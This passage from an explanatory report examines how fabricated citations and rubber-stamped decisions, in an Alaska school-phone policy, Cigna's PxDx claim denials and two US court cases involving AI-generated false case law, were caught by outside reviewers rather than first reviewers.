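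Bishop said this was a first draft, and that she had noticed the mistake and sent board members correct citations before they voted. If so, the author caught part of the error herself. The board adopted the resolution.

The *Beacon*'s reporters then found that the corrected version still cited a non-existent 2019 study, supposedly by the American Psychological Association, for the claim that pupils at schools with phone restrictions had less stress and better results. The new link led to a real study of mental health, which did not look at academic results. Because the linked source was now real, finding the error required reading the study instead of taking seconds to check whether it existed.

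Board members could have opened six links in a few minutes, but it is unclear whether any of them did. They may have had little reason to, because many people already favour restricting phones in schools, and readers rarely see a need to check a citation for a conclusion they agree with. The false citations gave the board a false picture of how much evidence it had, although the policy may still be right, since other research could support it.

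### Denials in bulk at a health insurer

The case of the American insurer Cigna is different because the facts are disputed and the company denies that its tool is AI. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's test or treatment. If it isn't, the system passes the claim to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

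At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take doctors 100 hours. Even five minutes per claim would take 25,000 hours. If the figures are right, the doctors could not have meaningfully reviewed individual claims. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that signing off a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. It said the review doesn't deny anyone care because patients have already been treated by then. This answers part of the criticism, but a patient may still have to pay for a test they have received, and the tool's speed is no evidence that its denials are right.

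Cigna's doctors could formally object, but the process reportedly let them sign without opening a patient's file. Patients received a letter giving a reason, such as that the test was not medically necessary. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor himself and thought the reason was wrong in his case. ProPublica reports that he kept appealing until an outside reviewer agreed with him. Most people lack his knowledge, and the reporters found a document in which Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one kind of denial.

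Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a court asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, so the ruling did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review the insurance claims. The number of denials also doesn't show how many errors there were, because many denials may have been correct under the patients' insurance plans.

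### Who found the errors

| Case | Who could have objected first | What was on paper | Who exposed the problem, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Police intelligence staff, commanders and the advisory group | Nothing from AI is known to have reached the group before the first decision; a detailed report came later | Journalists compared a leaked report with the Dutch police's account; an interviewee told inspectors about Copilot |
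| Deloitte | Deloitte's staff and the department | References and a court quotation | An academic recognised that a colleague's supposed book was implausible |
| Alaska | The commissioner, her department and the board | Six citations with links | The commissioner, by her own account, caught some; journalists followed the links and found more |
| Cigna | The company's doctors | A reason in a letter to the patient | Patients appealed; journalists obtained internal records |

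These cases give some support to the idea that written sources help outsiders more than the first reviewers. In Alaska and Australia, outsiders could disprove specific citations that people inside had not checked, or had not checked well enough. The Birmingham report had a similar effect without needing a citation, because outsiders could check a match with a date and an opponent. If the police had only told the group about the match in a meeting, *The Sunday Times* would have had no document to take to the Dutch police.

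But outsiders also needed access, because even an easily checked source is of little use to them in a confidential file. The Australian and Alaskan documents were public, while the Birmingham report became known through a leak. Cigna's patients could see the reason for a denial but not how long the doctor had spent on the claim.

The comparison is also biased towards this conclusion. Newspapers don't report an error that the first reviewer removed after opening a source, or one that went unnoticed in the output of a tool that provides no sources. Published cases will therefore tend to be those in which insiders missed the error and outsiders had something to check, even if sources help insiders just as often.

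### An error that a reviewer stopped

Courts are a good place to look for successful reviews because judges explain their decisions in public. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, retired judge Michael Wilner was serving as special master, a person the court appoints to handle particular questions. In 2025 he received a ten-page brief asking him to order the other side to hand over documents. One lawyer had used AI tools to prepare an outline, and lawyers at another firm had included it in the brief without checking the citations.

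Wilner wrote in his May 2025 order that the brief had at first persuaded him, or at least interested him. He looked up the cases it cited to learn more about them and found that two did not exist. He had nearly included them in his own ruling. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. He refused the request and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

His check was far from random, but opening three of the 27 citations at random would still have given a 72% chance of including at least one of the nine bad ones. Wilner also had an unusually strong reason to look, because he intended to use the cases in a public ruling under his own name. A panel member who only has to approve a shortlist has much less reason to check.

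When Wilner asked about the two cases, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that still contained other false material. They had removed what he pointed out without properly checking the rest, much as the Alaska department apparently did. When a reviewer finds a false source, a corrected copy is not evidence that the document is reliable.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer without catching that it relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in June 2025. The court suspected that AI had produced the false cases but could not be certain. The order gave its sources, so the wife could check them, and she had the strongest reason to because she had lost. A rejected job applicant has a similar reason to check but normally never sees the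 document that the panel approved.
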